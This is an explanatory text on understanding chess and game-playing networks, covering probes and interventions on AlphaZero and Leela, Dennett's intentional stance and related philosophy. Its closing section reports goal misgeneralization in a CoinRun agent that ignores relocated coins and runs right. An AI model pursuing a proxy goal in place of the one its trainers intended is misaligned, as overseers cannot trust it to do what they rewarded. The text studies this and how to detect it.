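McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts. For each concept, such as king safety, they first needed a formula that gives any position a value for that concept without using AlphaZero. They took some formulas from Stockfish 8, an old version with a hand-written evaluation function, and wrote 116 more for things like forks, pins and pairs of bishops.

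Next they ran AlphaZero's network on 100,000 positions from human games and recorded the activations z at one layer. The probe is a weighted sum of these, much like Samuel's evaluation function:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

A computer adjusts the weights w and the constant b until g(z) is as close as possible to the king-safety value across all these positions. It also keeps most of the weights at or near zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. The numbers in AlphaZero itself don't change. The researchers then tested the probe on 30,000 positions that weren't used to fit it.

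For concepts with a range of values, the score is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

If the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4 and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3, its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 2, every time would give a total of 8, so the probe's r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect probe.

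The position of the pieces already determines king safety, and a deterministic network can't add any information about the position that was not in its input. But it can put that information into a form that a simple sum can read, much as decrypting a picture makes it visible. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input and to an untrained network. If those probes do badly and the probe on the trained network does well, training must have made the difference.

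### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that probes predicted Stockfish 8's overall score with an r² above 0.75. The probes also detected fairly accurately whether a player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move. They did much worse on many concepts involving pawns, and a few concepts scored close to zero throughout. The network may still have these concepts, because the information may be spread over more activations than the probe could use.

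In all 12 positions where the probe most overestimated White's score compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore this capture because Stockfish's search follows exchanges of pieces to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network probably has to account for the capture on its own.

AlphaZero trained for a million steps. Many of the concepts could hardly be read from the network before about step 32,000, after which accuracy rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the human concepts. Material began to matter by step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the piece values were close to those in chess books.

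Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he had seen these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material and the one from step 32,000 a solid grasp of it. The later version won all 100 games between them. His judgment fits the probe results well, which is some evidence that the probes measure something relevant to how AlphaZero plays.

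The paper also bears on whether a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, would have found move 37. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' replies in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave about a 90% probability to the knight move 3...Nf6, and the other two gave about the same to the pawn move 3...a6. Nobody could have predicted from the training method which reply a new network would prefer. But many experts consider the two replies equally good, so networks may well agree more often when one move is clearly best.

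### Concepts without a name

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought of looking for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find new ones by starting from AlphaZero's own choices. In many positions, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's tree search preferred with sequences it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights v for which

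v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at each step of the two sequences, where v · z is the weighted sum of the activations. They kept v as simple as possible by penalising large weights. If v passes this test, it represents something that AlphaZero's preferred lines have more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that the preferred lines avoid.

Most of these candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers took, for each one, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from grandmaster games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

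Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
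| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

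The study is very small. Each grandmaster worked on only three or four concepts, different for each player, and results got worse on two of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues note that the training may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They could rule out a general effect like this for the earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, but the grandmasters had no such control. The scores therefore suggest that the players learned something from AlphaZero's lines, but are much weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts in the weights.

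Even the researchers find the concepts hard to put into words. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help anyone find the next move.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

The main objection to probes is that they can find information that the network never uses. A probe for king safety might be detecting whether the king has castled, which often goes with it. Or the network might contain the information as a by-product of some other calculation. McGrath and colleagues accept that their results show correlation, not causation. In one of those results, a probe can read Stockfish's measure of "imbalance" in the early layers, but this measure has almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

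Interventions can answer the objection. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used them on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. They switched off the tree search and studied only the policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network alone still plays far better than most amateurs. They wanted to know whether it takes its own later moves into account when choosing the next one.

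The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve those, and puzzles that Leela could not solve. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect that choice.

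Leela is convenient for this purpose because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The intervention goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the knight move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the knight move no longer works. Jenner and colleagues chose changes that hardly affected the smaller network's preferences, so that the difference would be hard to detect without looking ahead.
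3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for h4 with the saved ones.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the player's next move would land reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They made the same replacement on every other square except the one they had changed and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of the remaining squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

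They also found a route the information takes. Networks like Leela have attention heads, each of which uses a 64-by-64 table of weights to pass information between squares. In one head in layer 12, they zeroed the weight that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

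Finally, they trained a probe to read the player's move after Black's reply, the rook move in this example, from the network before Leela had made the knight move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The high accuracy is less surprising because they had selected puzzles that Leela solves and in which Black's reply is nearly forced. Anyone with the solution could also have predicted the rook move. The probe adds evidence that the network already represents that move when it chooses the knight sacrifice.

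These experiments identify at least part of a cause of the move. "Leela sacrificed the knight because of the checkmate on h4" now implies that disrupting the information about h4 will make the sacrifice less likely. Nunn's explanation of Deep Blue's bishop move did not imply anything similar about the machine.

An intervention can also mislead, because it may produce a combination of activations that no real position would, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Jenner and colleagues' comparisons with other squares and weights make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they still don't know exactly how the look-ahead works. The evidence is also weaker for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles the effects are smaller, and the single weight in layer 12 matters less than the other 4,095 together. The two squares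 are the same in 83% of the selected puzzles, usually because the reply captures a sacrificed piece, but in only 47% of the original set.

### How far the look-ahead goes

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer sequences. Leela's network contains some information about the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves, though a probe reads it much less accurately than the third. Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Disrupting the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares lines of play, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

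Cruz found that the results depend heavily on the type of position. The attention head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, especially if checkmate follows. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Cruz's probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but replacing the activations on those squares had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. The network may use this information indirectly, in a way the interventions missed, or not at all.

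Cruz concludes that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or doing "sophisticated pattern matching". A network that had learned thousands of typical combinations might represent the later moves of a familiar one without working them out.

Programs that play Sokoban provide another kind of evidence. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025) studies a network that has no separate search program but keeps some of its activations from one move to the next. Its solve rate improves by 4.7% if it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. This improvement would be hard to explain if the network only recognised patterns and responded to them.

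Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes to find the network's plan and interventions to show that the plan affects its moves. They suggest that the network searches from both ends of a solution at once. But according to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), most of their levels were simple and required little long-term planning. That paper tested probes on levels that a player can't solve just by taking the most promising step each time. It also describes a more precise intervention than that of Bush and colleagues, who added a set of numbers to the network's activations, which risks disturbing other information.

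Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that hold the plan. Many of its channels, which are grids of activations laid out like the level, represent how strongly the network tends to move in a given direction, soon or later. Once researchers know what a channel represents, they can read part of the plan directly from its grid.

### When Leela finds the right move and plays another

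An explanation from inside the network may describe a mechanism correctly and still predict the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose without the contributions of its later layers. In some puzzles, the network chose the right move at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues.

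The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Probes predicted the player's later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves, and interventions on that move had similar but somewhat smaller effects. Leela's value output was also higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose in 97% of cases. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

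Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Changes in random directions had much less effect.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but the 71.7% may overstate its role. Puzzle solutions are often attacking moves, so pushing the network towards attack should help it solve puzzles even if it never had the right answer. The change also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. In a tournament between the layers, the final output had a rating of 2,268 and the layer just before it 1,670, so the last layers are not generally harmful.

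Someone who had found the look-ahead mechanism and checked that it was working would have wrongly predicted that the network would choose the correct move in these puzzles. To predict the output, they would also have needed to know how strongly the rest of the network favoured other moves. Running the network is much easier and gives the exact answer.

Interventions on familiar positions also give little assurance about unfamiliar ones. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer, but they most likely never came up in training. An earlier version of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that small, deliberately chosen changes may mislead AlphaZero.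 Cruz proposes testing Leela's look-ahead on positions outside its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules, where memorised combinations would be less useful.

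## Dennett's chess computer: predicting a program by its goals and beliefs

The experiments on Leela explained its moves by examining the inside of the network. Most people who play against a program know nothing about its insides, yet they predict many of its moves by asking what a good player would do in its place. In 1971 Dennett argued that this is a legitimate way to predict a machine. Using a chess computer as his example, he compared it with two other ways and called all three "stances".

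### One move predicted in three ways

Suppose the computer is playing Black, and the two sides had equal material until White's rook captured a black rook on e8. The white rook now checks the king on h8 along the back row. The king can't move, because the rook attacks g8 and Black's own pawns stand on g7 and h7. Black's only legal replies are to take the white rook with the other rook, on d8, or to block the check by moving the bishop to f8, which lets White take the d8 rook for nothing. Chess players would call the recapture forced, even though the rules also allow the bishop move.

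Taking the physical stance means predicting the computer's reply from its physical state and the laws of nature. One would have to measure the charge on every transistor and trace the signal from White's last keystroke through the circuits until a move appeared on the screen. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be pointlessly laborious. The physical stance is mainly useful for breakdowns. Someone who knows no chess or programming can still predict that an unplugged computer won't reply.

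From the design stance, one assumes that every part works and traces the program's instructions. If the program counts material with Shannon's values and looks two half-moves ahead, the recapture leads to a score of 0 and the bishop move to +10, since White will then be two rooks up. A program playing Black picks the lower number, so it recaptures. This prediction would fail if a chip were faulty, or if the code had a bug and the person predicting had read only the manual.

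The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is good. A person using it credits the computer with goals, such as winning and keeping its pieces, and information, such as where the pieces stand, then predicts the most rational move given both. Someone who assumes that the computer wants to keep its other rook and knows that the bishop move would lose it can predict that the computer will recapture. This takes a second or two and requires no knowledge of the code.

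Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious". They fail if several moves are about equally good, if the person predicting is too weak a player to find the best move, or if the program has a weakness where that person assumed good design. Predicting this way can also lead people to see a purpose where there is none, as Kasparov may have done with Deep Blue's rook move.

Dennett wrote that the best chess computers of 1971 had become "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance". This is true if the aim is to predict their moves, which by Shannon's estimate would take a designer far too long. But designers can still use the design stance for other purposes, as Hoane must have done when he fixed Deep Blue's bug overnight. Dennett allows for this, since he treats the choice of stance as a practical decision and says that the same person can take the intentional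 stance as an opponent, the design stance as a redesigner and the physical stance as a repairman.

Dennett therefore thought it was misguided to worry about whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires. Someone who describes these as stored information and goal settings will make the same calculation and reach the same prediction.

### A belief that is nowhere in the code

A few years later, Dennett repeated a chess program designer's remark that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because anyone who knew this could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no instruction or stored sentence meaning anything like "get the queen out early".

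Shannon's formula shows how this can happen. It gives a tenth of a point for each available move, whichever piece makes it. After both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White has 29 legal moves. If White brings the queen out to h5, the number rises to 39, because the queen alone now has 13. If White plays a knight to f3, as most teachers would recommend, the number falls to 27, because the knight blocks the queen and a pawn. Counting only White's moves, the formula scores the queen move 1.2 points higher than the knight move, a difference of more than the value of a pawn. A deeper search might correct this, but a program that looked only one move ahead would bring its queen out and lose time when Black attacked it.

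Dennett used the example to argue against the view that believing something means having a sentence with that content stored in the head. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held a view of this kind. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), Fodor would count beliefs as real only if the pattern people see in behaviour also appears as a pattern of structures in the brain.

The early queen is a good counterexample for programs, because opponents can exploit the tendency even though nobody could find it by searching the code. But it doesn't show that beliefs never have a definite place inside a program. Leela's network contained information about a later move, in activations that researchers could locate and disrupt. Whether an attributed belief corresponds to something inside the program is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between two beliefs attributed to the same program.

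### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett uses an idea from data compression to address whether the belief about the queen is only a way of talking if nothing in the code corresponds to it. He printed six frames of 900 dots, each showing five black bars on a white background, with varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. Another way to describe the frame is to state the rule (ten black dots, ten white dots and so on) and then list the exceptions. By his definition, a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the full list, even if no one has thought of that description.

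If a fraction p of the dots are exceptions, then by a standard formula the shortest list of them takes on average about 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Dots that break the rule | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Stating the rule takes a few more bits. At 25% noise the bars are still visible and the rule still saves some bits. At 50% noise it saves none, and that frame has no pattern, even though the same program printed it.

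People often don't need to predict the exceptions. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. If both allow for their errors when they choose their odds, both get rich. Neither has to admit that his pattern is an illusion, because betting on an illusory pattern would have lost him money.

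He then applies this to a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, the cellular automaton in which Bedau's R pentomino grows. In principle one can build any computer there out of living and dead cells, though it might need around 10 trillion of them. The physical stance works perfectly in this world because a single rule determines everything that happens and every cell is visible. But predicting one chess move this way would mean updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times. Someone who realises that the pattern of cells is playing chess can predict the move just by looking for White's best one.

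Predictions from the intentional stance are wrong much more often than the cell-by-cell calculation, but they take almost no work. Dennett says that someone using the stance can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with 30.

Dennett accepts that two people may attribute different beliefs and desires to the same player, predict its moves about equally well overall, and still disagree about particular cases. He thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. For example, one observer might say that the program that keeps moving its queen wants to attack early, and another that it overrates the queen's safety in the open.

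An engineer can, however, investigate a program further than a person. The engineer can remove the tenth of a point per move and see whether the queen then stays on its starting square. If it does, neither observer was right about the cause, although both might still predict the program's moves well.

### McCarthy's thermostat and Newell's knowledge level

Computer scientists were developing similar ideas. In 1979 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked when it is acceptable to say that a machine believes or wants something. He treated legitimacy and usefulness as separate conditions. The attribution is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

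His simplest example was a thermostat, to which he attributed three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admitted that nobody needs to attribute beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He included it for much the same reason that mathematicians count 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would need arithmetic just for empty sets and single objects, but leaving out these cases makes the theory more complicated.

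According to McCarthy, attributing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure people know completely, but most useful for machines whose structure they hardly know. A thermostat is therefore a good example for checking what "belief" means when applied to a machine, though the word is more useful for describing a strong chess program.

Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the early chess programs, went further in 1982. Engineers already described a computer at several levels, from circuits through logic gates to the program. Newell proposed a level above the program, the knowledge level, which describes the system only by its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. Under the law that connects these, the system selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell regarded this level as being as real as the levels below it, but stressed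 that it gives only an incomplete account of behaviour.

Chess shows how incomplete a knowledge-level description can be. The rules determine the correct result of every position, so a system that knew everything that follows from them would play perfectly. Taken strictly, the knowledge level therefore implies that all programs that know the rules and want to win should be equally good. A weak program and Stockfish differ in what they can work out in the time available, and finding that out requires examining the programs themselves.

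### Programs that are not ideally rational

This is close to the main complaint in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), a 1981 essay by the American philosopher Stephen Stich. An ideally rational system would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself, but real believers aren't like that. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, people assume he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat them. A theory that defines belief by ideal rationality cannot describe his mistake.

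Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. The hard line is that people can't be described in terms of beliefs when they are irrational, so we have to switch to the design stance. Stich thinks this is plainly false for ordinary errors, such as a miscalculated bank balance. The soft line allows for limited memory or reasoning, and treats perfect rationality as a starting point that people correct from experience. Stich prefers the soft line but would give up the ideal of rationality altogether. He thinks people attribute beliefs by imagining themselves in the other person's place, so they have no trouble understanding the kinds of mistakes they make themselves.

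Stich's proposal seems better than the hard line for predicting people, but it works badly for game programs. Deep Blue missed a draw that Kasparov thought easy, and KataGo loses rings of stones that a human beginner could learn to save. Someone who assumed the program was ideally rational, or who imagined themselves in its place, would be misled in both cases. Predicting such mistakes requires knowing something about the program's design, such as how deep it searches or which positions came up in training. A defender of the soft line can account for this by saying that the program wants to win and believes whatever a search of a certain depth would show, but this already mixes the intentional stance with the design stance.

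Stich also objects to treating beliefs as mere instruments for prediction. Dennett had conceded that our view of people as believers would be upset if some of them turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled by radio. Stich replies that Dennett's theory gives no reason for this, because the puppets would be just as predictable as before.

*Real Patterns* answers part of this objection. In it, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but have definite positions and figure in true predictions, so they are more than "mere instruments". This doesn't fully answer the case of the puppets. If Kasparov had been right that human players were making Deep Blue's moves, an opponent could still have predicted those moves just as well by assuming that Deep Blue wanted to win, even though it was the human players who wanted to. Successful prediction shows that a goal is at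 work somewhere, but one may have to look inside to find out where.

### Whether the stance admits too much

Another worry is that almost anything could count as having beliefs. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there, and its behavior would never contradict this. Dennett considered this example and answered that the attribution adds nothing, because we could already predict that the lectern would stay put.

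Elaborate interpretations are more troublesome, because with a long enough codebook one could read a game of chess into a record of the weather. Millhouse (2021) proposes excluding them by measuring how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can interpret the system. A few lines of code are enough to turn a chess program's output into moves, while the codebook for the weather would have to be about as long as the game.

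A system may pass such a test and still lack much of what human intention involves. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, complains that people say AlphaGo "wanted" to win and "believed" a point was strategic without saying how the words apply. In his account, a human intention stores the result of earlier deliberation and commits the person to it, so that they can make other plans around it. Someone who intends to buy bread this afternoon can already plan tomorrow's sandwich. People also expect someone who acts intentionally to be aware of the action and skilled enough to do it reliably. Most people would call a beginner's single bullseye luck, even though the beginner was aiming at it.

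A chess program that begins a new search at every move is not committed to a plan in this way. It may print the moves it expects and then abandon that line on its next move, even if the opponent replied as predicted. The intentional stance works because the program's moves serve a goal, but saying "it plans to attack on the queen's side" implies a commitment the program doesn't have. Attributing goals to such programs is therefore much safer than attributing plans.

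### Whether understanding the code makes beliefs unnecessary

Dennett recommended the intentional stance for machines that are too complex to predict in other ways. A critic may conclude that we use words like "wants" only because we don't understand the code, and that we should drop them once we do.

Dennett had agreed with some of this in 1971. He wrote that a theorist who describes part of a system as reading a signal or giving a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", and has to repay it by showing how parts without intelligence do the job. Minimax provides that explanation for a chess program. "It saw the threat to its rook" can be replaced with a description of comparing numbers, which a clerk could do without knowing chess.

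In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) uses a fable to explain why talk of beliefs does not become redundant. A wire connects two boxes. Pressing button a on box A makes a red light flash on box B, and pressing button b makes a green light flash, with about one exception in a billion. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, and the string is almost never the same twice. Scientists open the boxes, find an ordinary deterministic computer in each, and trace every step from the incoming bits to the light. But they still can't say what the strings that cause red have in common, or tell which light a new string will cause without running it. If they alter a string, a third, amber light nearly always flashes.

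The builders then explain that each computer contains a large collection of facts about the world. Button a makes box A pick something it "believes" and send it in English, and button b makes it send something it "takes to be false". Box B translates the sentence, checks it against its own facts, and flashes red if it is true, green if it is false, and amber if the string is not a proper English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can make the red light flash by typing a true sentence, such as "Whales don't fly".

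The scientists could already explain each flash completely, but they had no description that covered all the red strings until they began to speak of truth and belief. Dennett grants that there must also be some immensely complicated description in terms of bits alone, but nobody could state it or use it. Whether box B understands the sentences is a separate question, which the American philosopher John Searle pressed about computers in general.

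The forced recapture illustrates the same point without a fictional story. Stockfish, Leela and the program in a cheap chess toy would all take the rook on e8, though their calculations have almost nothing in common. One could use the code to explain each program's move separately and never mention that all three avoid losing a rook for nothing. Understanding a chess program's code gives a better explanation of any single move, but it doesn't replace the explanation of what different programs have in common. The critic is right about thermostats, though, because their mechanism is so simple that talk of beliefs adds nothing.

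### Could the loser have castled?

The computer scientist David McAllester argues that a chess program has options to choose from, even though its state and input allow only one output. In a short answer quoted in Boylston Chess Club's *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005), he says that a program "considers" several moves and works out their consequences before it settles on one. Until it finishes, it has options in the same sense as a person who has not yet decided. "The computer could move that pawn" is true if it means that the move is a legal option for it. McAllester concludes that having options, which he equates with free will, is compatible with determinism.

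Legality alone seems too weak a test of what a chess program can do. If the programmer forgot to include castling, the rules of chess would still allow the program to castle, but in a clear sense it could not.

Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* (2003) describes two different chess programs that play a long series of games on the same computer, taking numbers from a pseudo-random generator when they need them. Suppose one program loses a game in which it would have done better to castle. Replaying the game from the same state won't show whether it could have castled, because the program will do the same again. Dennett suggests looking at what it does when the circumstances differ slightly, for instance when the generator supplies other numbers. If the program then often castles, it could have castled, and its failure to do so was something of a fluke. If it never castles under any such change,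 it could not have.

Engineers use the word this way when they want to know whether the program needs repair or was just unlucky. By the same test, Deep Blue could have played 37.Qb6, which it rejected only narrowly. The test depends on which changes count as slight, because any program could have castled if one may rewrite its code. People who think free will requires several possible futures from exactly the same state will also reply that Dennett has changed the subject, and examining a chess program cannot settle that dispute.

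In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the German philosopher Christian List tries to keep a stronger sense of "could have done otherwise". He sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states like beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities. And it must have causal control, meaning that those states make the difference to what it does. It would not perform an action without the relevant state, and it would perform it with the same state in similar circumstances.

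Samuel's checkers program comes close to meeting the condition of causal control, because reversing the sign of its piece advantage would have made it play to lose. To change its play systematically, someone would change that sign rather than individual steps of the calculation.

Alternative possibilities are harder to reconcile with determinism. List argues that whether a system is deterministic depends on the level of description. A complete description of a computer's memory allows only one next step, but a description in terms of goals and information leaves out most of the memory, so it fits many memory states that may lead to different actions. For example, Toga II's verdict on Regan's position depended on the size of a table in memory. Someone who describes only the position and the program has to say that either verdict was possible.

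None of this requires the system to be unpredictable. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses his order.

He nevertheless denies that a chess computer has free will. One can describe it as choosing the best move, or equally as a function that assigns a next position to each position, without mentioning choice. He would attribute free will only where the description that mentions choice is clearly the better explanation, as it often is with people.

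This may be right for a small program. But nobody could write out Stockfish's function as a table, and a shorter statement of it would presumably have to mention the scores that the program maximises. List briefly notes that someone might object in this way, and he accepts that if a system is too complex for any other explanation to be practical, the argument for free will applies to it as it does to people. He treats the success of an explanation as evidence of agency, not as its definition. If it were the definition, a program could lose its free will because somebody had found a simpler way to describe it.

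## The CoinRun agent: testing which goal a program has

When two observers attribute different goals to a trained program, as Dennett imagined, the difference may not show until the program's surroundings change. A well-known example is a program that plays CoinRun, a simple video game.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained this program for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call such a program an agent, which implies nothing about its mind. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

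After training the agent, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A randomly placed coin often lies on the way to the right, so a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent may have done 3.63 percentage points better only because it was better at surviving. In one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

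Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent ran past the coin less often than that, so seeing the coin may have had some effect, though evidently not much.

### Several goals fit the training

Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned exactly the same reward in every training level, so we can't determine which goal the agent learned from the record of its training games or from the reward rule.

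The goal "reach the wall" also fits the training record. To test it, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time passed through and kept going right. This is evidence that its goal is "move right" rather than "reach the wall".

The agent consists of an actor, which picks the actions, and a critic, which helps train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference to them. So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, and "what the agent values" depends on which of them we mean.

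When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that if the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could lie anywhere in quite a large region around it.

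In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nobody could have inferred this preference for colour over shape from the reward, because the goal in training was always both yellow and a line.

Armstrong and colleagues address the ambiguity openly with a method that compares the rewarded training images with unrewarded images from the new levels and produces two candidate goals, which here corresponded to getting the coin and going right. A person then picks one for the agent to train on, because the training rewards don't determine which goal is intended. Their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels after this training. That figure needs some caution because the method is proprietary and two of the researchers work for the company promoting it.

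### Agents and devices

Before asking which goal a program has, we can ask whether any goal explains its behaviour better than a list of reactions does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. A "device" explanation says directly what the system does in response to each input, such as turning when there is a wall ahead. An "agent" explanation says that the system takes the best actions for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

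P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent explanations under consideration, and D is the same for the device explanations.

The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 sets of reactions. Each agent heads for one balloon. In this table, a lower score means a better fit.

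| Path | Device score, −ln D | Agent score, −ln A | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | less than 1 in 100 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 99.9% |
| To the blue balloon, with detours | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 99.99% |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 8% |

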